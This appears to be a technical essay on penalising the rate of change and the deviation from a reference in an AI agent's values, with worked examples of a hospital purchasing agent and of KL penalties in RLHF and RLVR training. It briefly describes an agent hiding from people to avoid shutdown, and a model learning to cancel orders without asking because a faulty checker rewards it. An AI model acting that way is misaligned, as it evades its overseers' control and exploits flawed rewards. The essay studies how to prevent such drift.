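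Under this penalty, moving the values one unit gains the pressure p and incurs a penalty of c, so an agent that looks one step ahead leaves its values where they are as long as p is below c. With a pressure of 1 and a penalty strength of 9, this agent's values would never move, whereas under the squared penalty they reached 2.22 in twenty steps. If p exceeds c, the formula no longer has a minimum, and the values go as far as some other constraint allows. An agent that plans further ahead can move its values even when p is below c, because it counts the gain at every remaining step. With the same numbers, the move is worthwhile if the plan covers ten steps or more.

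The absolute penalty is the same for moving the values back as for moving them away. If a burst of strong pressure has moved the values by 2, for a penalty of 18, returning them incurs another 18, and a corrective push weaker than c has no effect. Staying displaced incurs no penalty. *Partially Lazy Gradient Descent for Smoothed Online Learning* (2026), which uses distance as its movement cost, has an example in which constant pressure drives two versions of an algorithm to the edge of the permitted region. The pressure then starts to rotate. The greedy version keeps following it and incurs further movement costs, while the lazy version stays at the edge and incurs none. Judged by movement alone, the lazy version is more stable.

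To exempt changes that reverse earlier drift from the penalty, the designer would have to specify which direction leads back, and the previous step's values do not contain that information. Zhou and colleagues can penalise only expected declines because a correct answer exists and determines which changes are declines. An exemption can also create a loophole. Turner and colleagues considered penalising only decreases in what an agent could achieve. An agent that expected people to shut it down could then hide from them without penalty, because hiding increases what it can achieve compared with being shut down. The researchers therefore penalised both increases and decreases.

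Another option is to cap each step at some size k, as trust-region methods do when they limit how far one training update may move a policy. The cap holds under any pressure, whereas under a squared penalty with λ = 9, a pressure of 90 would move the values by 10 in one step. But n steps can still add up to a displacement of nk, just as the hospital's thousand small updates added up.

The designer could instead limit the total movement over all steps, a constraint that *Online Convex Optimization with Continuous Switching Constraint* studies. Displacement from the starting values can't exceed the length of the path, so a limit of 2 keeps the values within 2 of where they started. A rule that makes each change smaller than the last by a fixed factor would also keep them bounded. However, useful learning counts towards the limit too, and an agent that has reached the limit through drift can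 no longer change its values.

| Rule | Cost of moving 2 in 10 steps | Cost of moving 2 in 1,000 steps | Limit on displacement | Moving back afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, λ = 9 | 1.8 | 0.018 | none | same cost at the same pace |
| Absolute penalty, c = 9 | 18 | 18 | none | 18 at any pace |
| Cap of 0.01 per step | not allowed | no cost | none | at least 200 steps |
| Total budget of 2 | no cost | no cost | 2 | not allowed |

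### The case for a rate penalty

A designer can penalise rapid changes in an agent's values without being able to say what the right values are. Goertzel treats this inability as normal because human goals are ambiguous and still evolving, so a precise copy of any one set of them is unlikely to give a human-level AI coherent goals.

A rate penalty also lets a considered revision stand. When the hospital raises the weight on quality from 0.8 to 0.85, the agent incurs a penalty of (λ/2)(0.05)² that night and nothing afterwards. A deviation penalty measured from 0.8 would apply every night the weight stayed at 0.85.

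A designer can add a rate penalty to an agent that has been running for years, and the penalty won't push the agent's values in any direction. Adding a penalty for deviation from a fixed reference that late is riskier, because it gives the agent a reason to reverse old changes at once, causing the harm that Naiff and Goel warn of.

Central banks face a similar choice, because inflation is the rate at which the price level changes. Suppose the target is 2 per cent a year and prices rise by 5 per cent. A bank that targets inflation aims for 2 per cent the next year and leaves prices about 3 per cent above their old path, while a bank that targets the price level has to hold inflation below 2 per cent until prices return to that path. *Price Level Targeting vs. Inflation Targeting* (Svensson, 1996) shows that inflation targeting lets the variance of the future price level grow without bound,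 as a rate penalty does for values. Many economists expected price-level targeting to make inflation less steady in the short run. The published version, *Price-Level Targeting versus Inflation Targeting* (Svensson, 1999), finds that it makes inflation steadier when output is at least moderately persistent, but this result depends on how a central bank responds to the wider economy, which has no counterpart in the agent's formula. Recent policy has favoured leaving past misses uncorrected. In *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, Powell (2025) announced that the US Federal Reserve had dropped its "makeup" strategy of aiming for inflation moderately above 2 per cent after a long spell below it. The Bank of Canada, in *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework*, has kept its 2 per cent inflation target for 2027 to 2031. Its consultation report, *Stakeholder views on the 2026 monetary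 policy framework renewal*, notes that a price-level target would probably have required faster interest-rate rises during the pandemic, and that Canadians want prices to fall, not just rise more slowly.

The remaining argument for a rate penalty is that slow change gives people time to notice and act. If the largest acceptable displacement is 1, a constant pressure of 1 moves the agent's values that far in nine steps when λ is 9 and in ninety when λ is 90. This assumes that the values start out acceptable and that the pressure doesn't suddenly grow. Designers who can't count on steady pressure would do better with a cap on the change per step, which guarantees a minimum number of steps before the values reach the limit.

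The number of steps is also a poor guide to the time available. The 458 updates that changed the hospital's orders took more than a year at one a night, but would take less than eight minutes at one a second.

Overseers also have to keep checking the agent. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* reports that agents tended to break their instructions more often as their work went on, particularly under pressure, and concludes that organisations cannot rely on checks made at the start. The codebases were small and the instructions somewhat contrived, so drift in ordinary work may be faster or slower, but an initial check would miss gradual drift whatever its speed. A rate penalty needs no reference in the objective, but overseers still need one to compare the agent with, or they will miss what the hospital's engineer missed.

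When they find that the weight has fallen to 0.3, they must also be able to correct it. Correcting it overnight would incur a large penalty, so they would have to lift the penalty for that update or restore the weight gradually. If they restored it at the pace it drifted, the agent would keep ordering the cheaper drugs until the 543rd night of the correction.

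## Penalising deviation from a reference

A deviation penalty would start to undo the hospital's drift before anyone noticed it. With β above zero, the term (β/2)|v − v_ref|² is back in the formula. The agent's next values are again where the slope is zero, which now means that λ(v − v_t) + β(v − v_ref) = p. Writing the values as displacements from the reference turns this into

λ(x_{t+1} − x_t) + βx_{t+1} = p,

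and solving for x_{t+1} gives the update

x_{t+1} = ρx_t + p/(λ + β), with ρ = λ/(λ + β).

The retention factor ρ is the share of the displacement that remains after one step without pressure. It is 1 for a pure rate penalty, and any positive β makes it less than 1.

With λ = 9 and β = 1, ρ is 0.9. Under a constant pressure of 1, each step keeps nine-tenths of the displacement and adds 0.1, so after twenty steps the displacement is 0.88. If the pressure then stops, each step removes a tenth of what is left, and after twenty more steps the displacement is 0.11.

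| Step | Displacement with λ = 9, β = 0 | Displacement with λ = 9, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| 20 (pressure stops) | 2.22 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 2.22 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 2.22 | 0.01 |

### Offset and half-life

While the pressure lasts, the values settle where one step leaves them unchanged. Setting x_{t+1} equal to x_t in the update gives the offset, x = p/β, which is 1 in the example. The rate penalty doesn't affect the offset, because that penalty is zero once the values stop moving. Doubling β halves the offset, but no finite β removes it, so an agent under constant pressure never fully returns to its reference.

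The update can also be written as

x_{t+1} − x_t = (1 − ρ)(p/β − x_t),

which means that each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the offset, here a tenth. Economists call this partial adjustment. In the standard model that King and Thomas (2003), in *Partial Adjustment without Apology*, review, a firm closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its present workforce and the one it wants. The rule follows if the cost of hiring rises with the square of the number hired, which is a rate penalty on employment.

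The rule fits whole industries better than single factories. King and Thomas cite monthly data from seven manufacturing plants, where employment stayed constant for long periods and then jumped, although the total moved smoothly. Similarly, if a chain of hospitals averaged the weights of a hundred purchasing agents, the average might move smoothly back towards 0.8 while some agents had already jumped back to 0.8 and others hadn't moved.

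Once the pressure stops, n steps multiply the displacement by ρⁿ. It has halved when ρⁿ = 1/2, so the half-life is

ln 2 / ln(1/ρ).

For ρ = 0.9, the half-life is 6.6 steps. It depends only on the ratio of λ to β. Raising λ from 9 to 90 leaves the offset at 1 but lengthens the half-life to 63 steps, because a rate penalty slows the return as well as the drift. With λ at zero, the values return in a single step.

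Traders use a continuous-time version of this equation, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, to model prices that revert to an average. Its half-life is ln 2/θ, where θ is the speed of reversion (*RAmmStein*, 2026). For the agent, θ is ln(1/ρ). Sampling the process at regular intervals gives the step-by-step form (*Multi-asset optimal execution and statistical arbitrage strategies under Ornstein-Uhlenbeck dynamics*, 2021).

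A planner that minimises the total over many steps settles at the same offset but gets there sooner. Its best plan satisfies

λ(x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}) = βx_t − p,

and over a long plan the gap to the offset shrinks by a factor r at each step, where r + 1/r = 2 + β/λ. With λ = 9 and β = 1, r is 0.72 and the half-life is 2.1 steps. After twenty steps of pressure this planner is very close to 1, instead of at 23.3 as under the pure rate penalty.

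All of this assumes that a penalty on the values can move them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a case where that is less certain. They study language models that learn from an automatic checker, and add a squared penalty on how far the relative probability of two responses has moved from its reference level. In their bound on the deviation, the part left over from the start decays exponentially, but the part due to continuing pressure from the checker can last. The penalty's effect also depends on how strongly the model's parameters influence that relative probability, and the bound requires this influence to stay above some fixed level. If the influence fell to zero, no penalty, however large, would reduce the deviation.

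### Random pressure

Random pushes no longer add up without limit. Suppose again that the pressure at each step is independent of earlier steps, with mean zero and variance σ². Each step keeps a share ρ² of the variance in the displacement and adds σ²/(λ + β)². The two effects balance when the variance is

σ²/(β(β + 2λ)).

With σ = 1, λ = 9 and β = 1, the variance is 0.053, so the standard deviation is 0.23. After ten thousand steps it is still 0.23, compared with 11.1 under the pure rate penalty.

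Here the rate penalty is useful. Raising λ from 9 to 90 cuts the standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.07, because values that change more slowly average over more of the pushes. This only works if the pushes cancel out. If each push has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the standard deviation for λ = 9 rises to 0.71. As the correlation approaches 1, the standard deviation approaches σ/β, which again does not depend on λ.

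*Drift No More?* (2025) looked for a similar pattern in conversations with language models. It measured how far a model's behaviour had diverged at each turn, then fitted a straight line to predict the next change in divergence from the current divergence. In the formula here, that line has slope ρ − 1 and crosses zero at the offset. The slopes were negative, which would indicate a pull back towards a resting point. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated resting point fell from 20.4 to 17.6 when the conversation included reminders.

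The rank correlation between divergence and its next change was stronger than −0.7. Scores that varied independently around a fixed average would give a correlation of about −0.7, because a lower score tends to follow an unusually high one. A process with ρ = 0.9 that had settled down would give only about −0.22. Noisy measurements could therefore produce the strong correlation even if the underlying behaviour drifted slowly and never returned.

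### Choosing the two strengths

A designer can use these formulas in reverse. The offset determines β. If p is the strongest pressure likely to last and d is the largest tolerable displacement, then β = p/d. The wanted half-life h then determines λ:

ρ = 2^(−1/h) and λ = βρ/(1 − ρ).

For the hospital, the nightly shift of 0.0005 under a pure rate penalty gives only the ratio of p to λ, so we can choose units in which p is 1 and λ is 2,000. If the hospital tolerates a displacement of 0.1, β must be 10, and the agent's weight on quality settles at 0.7. The agent switches to the cheaper drugs when that weight falls below about 0.571, so it goes on buying the better ones however long the finance office complains.

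With λ still at 2,000, the half-life is 139 nights, which the hospital may find too slow. To shorten it to 30 nights without changing the offset, the hospital would have to lower λ to about 428. But the first night of complaints would then shift the weight by 0.0023 instead of 0.0005, and an engineer would have less time to react. The hospital could instead leave λ alone and raise β to 47, which also gives a half-life of 30 nights and reduces the offset to 0.021. However, the weight would then resist the hospital's own corrections nearly five times as strongly.

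Instead of a half-life, we can set a maximum number of steps for an agent to recover. The contracts in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) let an agent break a soft rule if it returns to within δ of full compliance in at most k steps, and they require this recovery with a stated probability. Without pressure, the displacement here takes ln(x/δ)/ln(1/ρ) steps to fall from x to δ. If the complaints stopped, the weight would take 3.3 half-lives to go from 0.1 below its reference to 0.01 below it, or about a hundred nights if the half-life is 30 nights.

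The estimate of p is the weak point in this method. If the finance office complained three times as hard as expected, the offset with β = 10 would be 0.3, and the agent would buy the cheaper drugs. The half-life would still be as designed, so a test of how fast the agent recovers would not reveal the mistake.

The two strengths also appear together in machine learning practice. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) fine-tunes diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. The coefficient β_old sets the penalty on change from a recent version of the model, as λ does here, and β_init sets the penalty on distance from the original pretrained model. The paper found that a large β_init makes training more stable but can slow learning.

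### Other shapes of penalty

The squared penalty pulls the values back with a force of βx, which is strong when they are far from the reference and shrinks to zero as they approach it, so even a weak pressure leaves an offset. The pull depends on the shape of the penalty.

An absolute penalty, c|x|, pulls equally hard at every distance from the reference. If the pressure p is weaker than c, values at the reference stay there, and displaced values move back by (c − p)/λ at each step until they reach it exactly. If the pressure is stronger than c, the values move away by (p − c)/λ at each step and never stop. Underestimating the pressure therefore leads to a larger offset with the squared penalty, but to unlimited drift with the absolute one. Using both penalties prevents unlimited drift. The offset is then zero for pressures up to c and (p − c)/β for stronger ones.

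A hard limit forbids the values from moving more than a fixed distance from the reference. Within that distance the limit has no effect, so the values drift as they would under a rate penalty alone until they reach the edge. The designer can also leave a margin around the reference and apply a squared penalty only to the part of the displacement beyond it. Values outside the margin then return to its edge and stop. The table compares the four shapes, each combined with a rate penalty of λ = 9.

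| Penalty on displacement | Pressure of 1 lasts | Pressure of 2 lasts | Pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, β = 1 | settles at 1 | settles at 2 | halves every 6.6 steps |
| Absolute, c = 1.5 | stays at 0 | grows by 0.06 a step without limit | shrinks by 0.17 a step to exactly 0 |
| Hard limit at 1 | stops at 1 | stops at 1 | stays where it is |
| Squared beyond a margin of 0.5, β = 1 | settles at 1.5 | settles at 2.5 | returns only to 0.5 |

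Control engineers have long experience with most of these shapes. An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs, and those parameters can drift. Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, recall that an experimental X-15 aircraft with an early adaptive controller crashed in 1967, and that decades of work on more robust methods followed. One of these methods, leakage, shrinks the parameters by a small fraction at every step. Gibson and Acharya point out that this is the same as adding a squared penalty on the parameters, so leakage penalises deviation from a reference of zero.

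*Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) explains why a controller's parameters can drift even after it has stopped a beam from vibrating. Little vibration is left to learn from, and measurement noise moves the parameters. The purchasing agent would be in a similar position in a market where the better drugs are always cheaper.

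Every remedy that Paredes Salazar and Goel list has a drawback. Leakage may bias the values the parameters settle at. Projection, which enforces a hard limit, requires bounds that may be hard to determine in advance. A dead zone, which stops the controller from adapting while its error is small, may stop it too early. They propose freezing the parameters once the vibration has stayed low for long enough. In their experiments, freezing kept the parameters bounded and the beam's vibration low, whereas without it the parameters drifted and the vibration came back. Freezing suits a controller that is performing well when it stops adapting, but it would also preserve any drift that had already happened.

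*Lecture Notes Control Aerospace Systems Bertinoro 2022 ver2* (2022) shows that leakage has a further drawback. It moves the system's resting point even when nothing disturbs the system, because it pulls the parameters towards zero and the right parameters are somewhere else. One remedy in the notes is to switch off the leakage inside a region known to contain the right parameters. This is the penalty with a margin, and for values it would suit a designer who trusts a range more than any single number. A hospital might be sure that the weight on quality should be between 0.75 and 0.85, but not know where in that range. The penalty would then do nothing to counter random pressure, which could move the weight anywhere in the range.

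This use of a margin needs a known region, which engineers don't always have. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis, 2024) describes a controller that prevents drift without a known bound on the disturbance or on the unknown parameter.

A hard limit is attractive mainly because it guarantees that the weights stay within a set distance of the reference. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) compares a limit on how far a network's weights may move from their pretrained values with a penalty on the same distance. After each update, projection returns any weights outside the limit to its boundary, so the limit holds even with a crude optimiser. A penalty gives weaker assurance, because how far the weights move depends on how strongly the training loss pushes them and how well the optimiser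 works.

But a limit that is part of the update rule covers only the changes that rule makes. In the lecture notes, the proof for projection assumes that no disturbance acts directly on the parameters, whereas the proofs for leakage allow one. If somebody edited the hospital agent's weight by hand, a deviation penalty would begin to reverse the edit at the next update, but a hard limit would do nothing unless the edit went past it.

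KL penalties also guarantee a limit on how far a model moves from its reference, though the limit can be loose. Moya and colleagues consider a model that starts at the reference and earns a reward of 1 when the checker accepts its response and 0 otherwise. If training follows the objective's gradient exactly, the KL divergence from the reference can't exceed (1 − a)/β, where a is the acceptance rate at the start and β is the penalty's weight. The probability of any kind of response can then change by at most the square root of half that bound. With a = 0.6, the limit is 0.14 when β = 10 and 1.41 when β = 0.1. The second limit has no effect, because a probability can't change by more than 1.

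### When the values do not return

So far the pressure has not depended on the agent's values, but sometimes drift creates more pressure in the same direction. For example, as the purchasing agent gives more weight to price, the finance office may start to expect lower bills and complain more about the remaining expensive orders.

The simplest way to model this is to add κx_t to the pressure, where κ is the extra pressure per unit of displacement. The update becomes

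x_{t+1} = ((λ + κ)x_t + p)/(λ + β),

so a step without outside pressure multiplies the displacement by (λ + κ)/(λ + β). The values return only if this factor is below 1, which means that κ must be less than β. When it is, the offset under a constant outside pressure is p/(β − κ).

| κ, with λ = 9 and β = 1 | Factor per step | Offset under a pressure of 1 | After the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|
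| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | halves every 6.6 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 2 | halves every 13.5 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 10 | halves every 69 steps |
| 1 | 1.00 | none, grows without limit | stays where it is |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | none, grows without limit | doubles every 14 steps |

The strength of the rate penalty does not affect whether the values return. With κ = 1.5 and β = 1, raising λ from 9 to 90 lengthens the doubling time from 14 steps to 127, but the displacement still grows. As κ approaches β from below, the agent recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly, which gives some warning that its values may stop returning.

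Moya and colleagues found a feedback loop of this kind in training with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. The reward pushes the model towards those errors, and one term in their equation for this push is proportional to the errors' current share of the accepted answers, so a larger share can make further growth faster. Another term can work against the growth, depending on whether learning to give right answers also makes the accepted errors more likely.

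An agent's own earlier messages may have a similar effect. Menon and colleagues suspected that agents drift more when these messages are in their context. They had a model pursue profit for fifteen steps and then told it to minimise emissions for ten, applying pressure against the current goal in both phases. Model families differed widely in how much they kept pursuing profit after the switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched well with its reasoning mode on. The experiment doesn't measure κ, and the pressure in the second phase may explain part of the result, but it shows that some agents struggle to abandon a goal they have already been pursuing.

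A system can also lose its stability when an outside disturbance passes a threshold. The Bertinoro lecture notes describe an adaptive controller, without leakage, that has to follow a constant target against a constant disturbance. If the disturbance is smaller than the target, the system settles from any starting point. If it is larger, the system still has a resting point but diverges from it unless it starts exactly there. If the two are equal, the system circles the resting point forever, staying bounded but never settling.

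Real feedback rarely keeps growing in proportion to displacement. If it rises and then levels off, the agent can have several resting points, and where it ends up depends on how far a disturbance has pushed it. Suppose the hospital uses λ = 2,000 and β = 10, so that the weight on quality rests at 0.7 under the usual complaints, and that once the agent starts buying the cheaper drugs, the finance office builds the savings into its budget and triples its pressure. Below a weight of 0.571, the offset is then 0.3, and the weight has another resting point at 0.5.

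If a bad batch of feedback lowers the weight to 0.6, it climbs back to 0.7, but if the batch lowers it to 0.55, it keeps falling to 0.5 and stays there. In a test with only small disturbances, this agent would always recover. The hospital can remove the lower resting point by raising β above about 13. With β = 14, the weight would recover to 0.586 even under the tripled pressure, which is high enough for the agent to go back to the better drugs. The extra complaints would then stop, and the weight would climb to 0.73.

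### Resistance to good changes

The main objection to a deviation penalty is that it resists good changes as much as bad ones. Moya and colleagues give a small example in which the checker accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, so it doesn't push the model towards either. If the model already favours the right answer more than the reference does, the penalty gradually reduces that preference. A model that had gone from giving the right answer 60 per cent of the time to 90 per cent would drift back towards 60, which counts as a perfect return under the definition used here.

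How much of a good change survives depends on what supports it. Suppose evidence about degraded drugs pushes the hospital's weight towards a better value, at a distance g from the reference, with a force of s for each unit of the gap that remains. The weight settles where s(g − x) = βx, which is at

x = sg/(s + β).

If s equals β, the agent makes half the improvement, so a hospital that wanted to go from 0.8 to 0.85 would get 0.825. The shortfall is proportional to g, which the designer doesn't know in advance. A designer who knew how far the reference was from the right values would have no reason to use that reference. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies the same problem with leakage, where the bound on the remaining error grows with the size of the unknown parameter, so an engineer can't calculate the bound beforehand.

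Image classifiers show the effect. A common way to train one is to start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and to penalise the squared distance from its weights. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that on collections unlike ImageNet, this penalty did worse than an ordinary one that pulls the weights towards zero.

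One reply is that β can differ between dimensions. The formula works separately for each entry in the list of values, so each can have its own β, and with it its own offset and half-life. If the hospital's agent also had a weight on delivery time, the hospital could set β to 100 for quality and 5 for delivery. With λ at 2,000, a lasting pressure of 1 would move the weight on quality by 0.01, with a half-life of 14 nights, and the weight on delivery by 0.2, with a half-life of 278 nights. The agent could then learn a good deal about delivery while its weight on quality barely moved.

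The evidence for this reply is mixed. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* tried anchoring only some layers of the network to their old weights, so that the upper layers could specialise in the new task. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) varied the strength of the penalty for each weight according to its Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight. The researchers expected this to beat a uniform penalty but found no significant difference in accuracy on the new task. But a designer who varies β to protect certain values would care more about how well those values survived, and the result might have been different on that measure.

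Varying β by dimension also doesn't help when the good and bad changes are in the same dimension, as they are for the hospital's weight on quality. The hospital could make the penalty stronger below 0.8 than above it, which would work as long as the weight should never fall. But if the wards later learned that they had been paying extra for quality that made no difference to patients, the weight should fall, and the stronger penalty would discourage that change.

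Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. A penalty calculated only from the model, the reference and the checker's verdicts doesn't depend on which accepted answers are actually correct. It therefore can't guarantee that errors will become rarer without correct answers becoming rarer too, although this may happen in a particular case. They add the missing information by having someone audit a sample of the accepted answers, and use the results to correct the training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The hospital could similarly check how a shift in the weight had affected patients and, if it had helped them, revise the reference so that the penalty stopped reversing the shift.

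## Applying the two penalties when training a language model

Developers of language models use both penalties, though rarely to stabilise the model's values. They penalise changes in the policy, which is the probability the model gives to each possible response to a prompt. Limiting how far each update moves the policy keeps training from breaking down, and penalising the policy's distance from that of a frozen copy discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Both penalties restrain the model's values only as far as those values show in its responses to the training prompts. Neither applies after training, when the model's behaviour may still drift within a conversation.

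### Limiting each update

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a batch of responses, and the trainer adjusts its parameters to make the better ones more likely. A response's advantage is how much better its reward was than expected. Trainers prefer to make several adjustments from one batch, but each adjustment moves the policy further from the one that produced the batch, so the batch becomes a worse guide to the next adjustment. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warn in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that such reuse often leads to destructively large updates.

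An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximises the expected advantage at each update while keeping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies below a limit δ. The theory behind TRPO suggests using a penalty instead of a limit, but it is hard to find one penalty strength that works across different problems, or even throughout a single training run.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, is a simpler method that divides each action's new probability by its old one and clips the ratio, usually at 0.8 and 1.2. Raising a good action's probability above 1.2 times its old value doesn't improve the objective further, and neither does lowering a bad action's probability below 0.8 times. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full, so training can reverse an update that has overshot.

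Schulman and colleagues tested several limits on policy change on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with no limit averaged −0.39, and clipping averaged 0.82. A KL penalty on change from the old policy averaged 0.72 at the best fixed strength, and 0.74 when the trainer doubled the strength after updates that were too large and halved it after updates that were too small.

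PPO replaces the old policy with the new one at the end of each round, so the clip limits only the rate of change. An action with a probability of 0.01 can become 1.2 times as likely in every round, which is within the permitted range, and reach a probability of about 0.8 after 24 rounds.

### Staying near a frozen model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with the reward model. Because the reward model is only an approximation, the language model may learn to produce responses that score well but that people wouldn't like. Developers therefore subtract a deviation penalty, β·KL(π‖π_ref), from the objective, where π is the current policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

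*ARMOR* (2026) calls the penalty on deviation from a reference model the standard defence against overoptimisation. Early RLHF systems subtracted this penalty from the reward. Trainers of reasoning models often put it in the loss function instead, so that it doesn't discourage long responses.

Many reasoning models are trained with rewards from an automatic checker, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. The usual GRPO objective clips changes from a recent policy and penalises KL divergence from a frozen reference policy, so it limits both how fast the policy changes and how far it moves from the reference.

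### The exact solution for one round

Suppose a trainer could find the best policy in each round exactly, and that each response has a fixed reward r. Let π_k be the policy after round k. With KL penalties in place of the squared distances, the next policy maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − λ·KL(π‖π_k),

where E[r] is the average reward under π. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every response:

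r − β ln(π/π_ref) − λ ln(π/π_k).

Solving for π gives

π_{k+1} ∝ π_ref^{β/(β+λ)} · π_k^{λ/(β+λ)} · exp(r/(β+λ)).

The sign ∝ means we divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. The first two factors together form a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and the previous one, and the third gives more weight to responses with high rewards. Sokota and colleagues give the same solution for magnetic mirror descent.

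Taking logarithms turns this into the update for the squared penalties. With two possible responses, let x be the log of the odds between them, minus the same quantity for the reference policy. Then

x_{k+1} = ρx_k + p/(λ + β),

where p is the difference between their rewards. The offset is still p/β and the retention factor is still λ/(λ + β), but both now apply to log odds.

Suppose the hospital replaces its purchasing agent with a language model. The reference model cancels a standing order without asking in 1% of cases, and a faulty checker gives this response 1 more reward than asking first. The trainer uses λ = 10. After 60 rounds, the trainer corrects the checker so that both responses earn the same reward.

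| Round | Probability of cancelling, β = 0 | Probability of cancelling, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.023 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.026 |
| 60 (checker corrected) | 0.80 | 0.027 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 0.010 |

With the rate penalty alone, the model still cancels orders four times out of five after the correction. With both penalties, the probability of cancelling never exceeds 0.027, and the displacement then halves about every seven rounds.

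How well the deviation penalty keeps the model close to the reference depends on the size of β relative to the reward. The odds of cancelling settle at exp(p/β) times their reference value. This factor is about 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the model would end up cancelling without asking 99.6 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the pressure doesn't depend on the policy. Sokota and colleagues prove convergence for a more general case, which includes two-player games where each player's best move depends on the other's policy. At each step, the KL divergence between the policy training settles on and the current one is multiplied by at most λ/(λ + β), the retention factor again. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance near the final policy, the guaranteed return is only half as fast as in the example.

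The proof requires that the pressure not reinforce itself, which rules out the runaway drift that occurs when κ is larger than β. The product λβ must also be at least L², where L limits how sharply the pressure can respond to a change in the policy. In addition, β must be above zero, because at zero the squared-distance version of the algorithm can circle or diverge in such games at any step size, so a stronger rate penalty doesn't help. The reference also has to stay fixed, since *NashDreamer* reports no known convergence results for an algorithm of this kind that switches its reference or gradually changes the penalty's strength.

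### Why the penalty can look like early stopping

With β at zero and a constant reward r, k rounds multiply the starting probabilities by exp(kr/λ). Solving a single problem with only a deviation penalty of strength b would multiply them by exp(r/b), so the results are identical when b = λ/k. The equivalent deviation penalty therefore weakens as training goes on. At λ = 10, its strength is 1/6 after 60 rounds and 1/60 after 600.

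Stopping rate-limited training early is therefore equivalent to using a stronger anchor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a similar result in an experiment with GPT-3 models. Paying people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained the language models against these smaller reward models.

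The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues fitted the score with d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't raise it at any given divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others have since found the same rise and fall in methods that optimise a policy directly, without a reward model.

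The exact solution may explain why the penalty made no difference. If training starts at the reference and the reward never changes, every choice of λ, β and the number of rounds multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(cr) for some number c. The settings change only c, so two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference are the same policy. Real training takes noisy, approximate steps, so its policies may not have this form. Gao and colleagues also observed that PPO's implicit penalty on change from a recent policy seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

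Without a KL penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Steady movement in one direction would produce this growth, since KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. Random changes to the policy would have partly cancelled out, and the divergence would have grown only in proportion to the number of steps.

Early stopping and a deviation penalty are no longer equivalent once the reward changes. If the hospital's trainer had stopped after 20 rounds, the model would have cancelled orders without asking 6.9 per cent of the time. Nothing in further training on an unrelated task with only a rate penalty would push that figure down, whereas a deviation penalty would remove a share of the earlier displacement from the reference in every later round.

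### Why gradient training returns more slowly

Training a large language model takes small steps along the gradient of the objective, because no one can compute the exact solution. These steps can be far too weak to make a response common again once the model has almost stopped giving it.

The hospital's reference model asks before cancelling with a probability of 0.99. If the present model asks with probability π, a small increase in the log odds of asking lowers the KL penalty at the rate

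βπ(1 − π)(ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(π/(1 − π))).

The last bracket is the displacement in log odds. The exact solution removes a fixed fraction of it each round. Here the factor π(1 − π) multiplies the displacement, and this factor is close to zero when π is close to zero.

With β = 1, the pull is about 1.15 if the model asks half the time. If it asks once in a million cases, the displacement is four times as large, but the pull is only 0.00002. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 would need about 58,000 steps to raise the probability from one in a million to one half, while the exact update with λ = 10 and β = 1 would need 15 rounds.

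The pull of the reward contains the same factor, so the factor changes how fast the policy moves but not the offset. Pressure moves the policy fastest when both responses are common, and once one is very rare, neither the penalty nor a corrected reward can quickly bring it back. The squared penalty on relative probability that Moya and colleagues analyse avoids this weakness in their example with two responses, because its pull on the log odds is proportional to the displacement, however rare one response has become.

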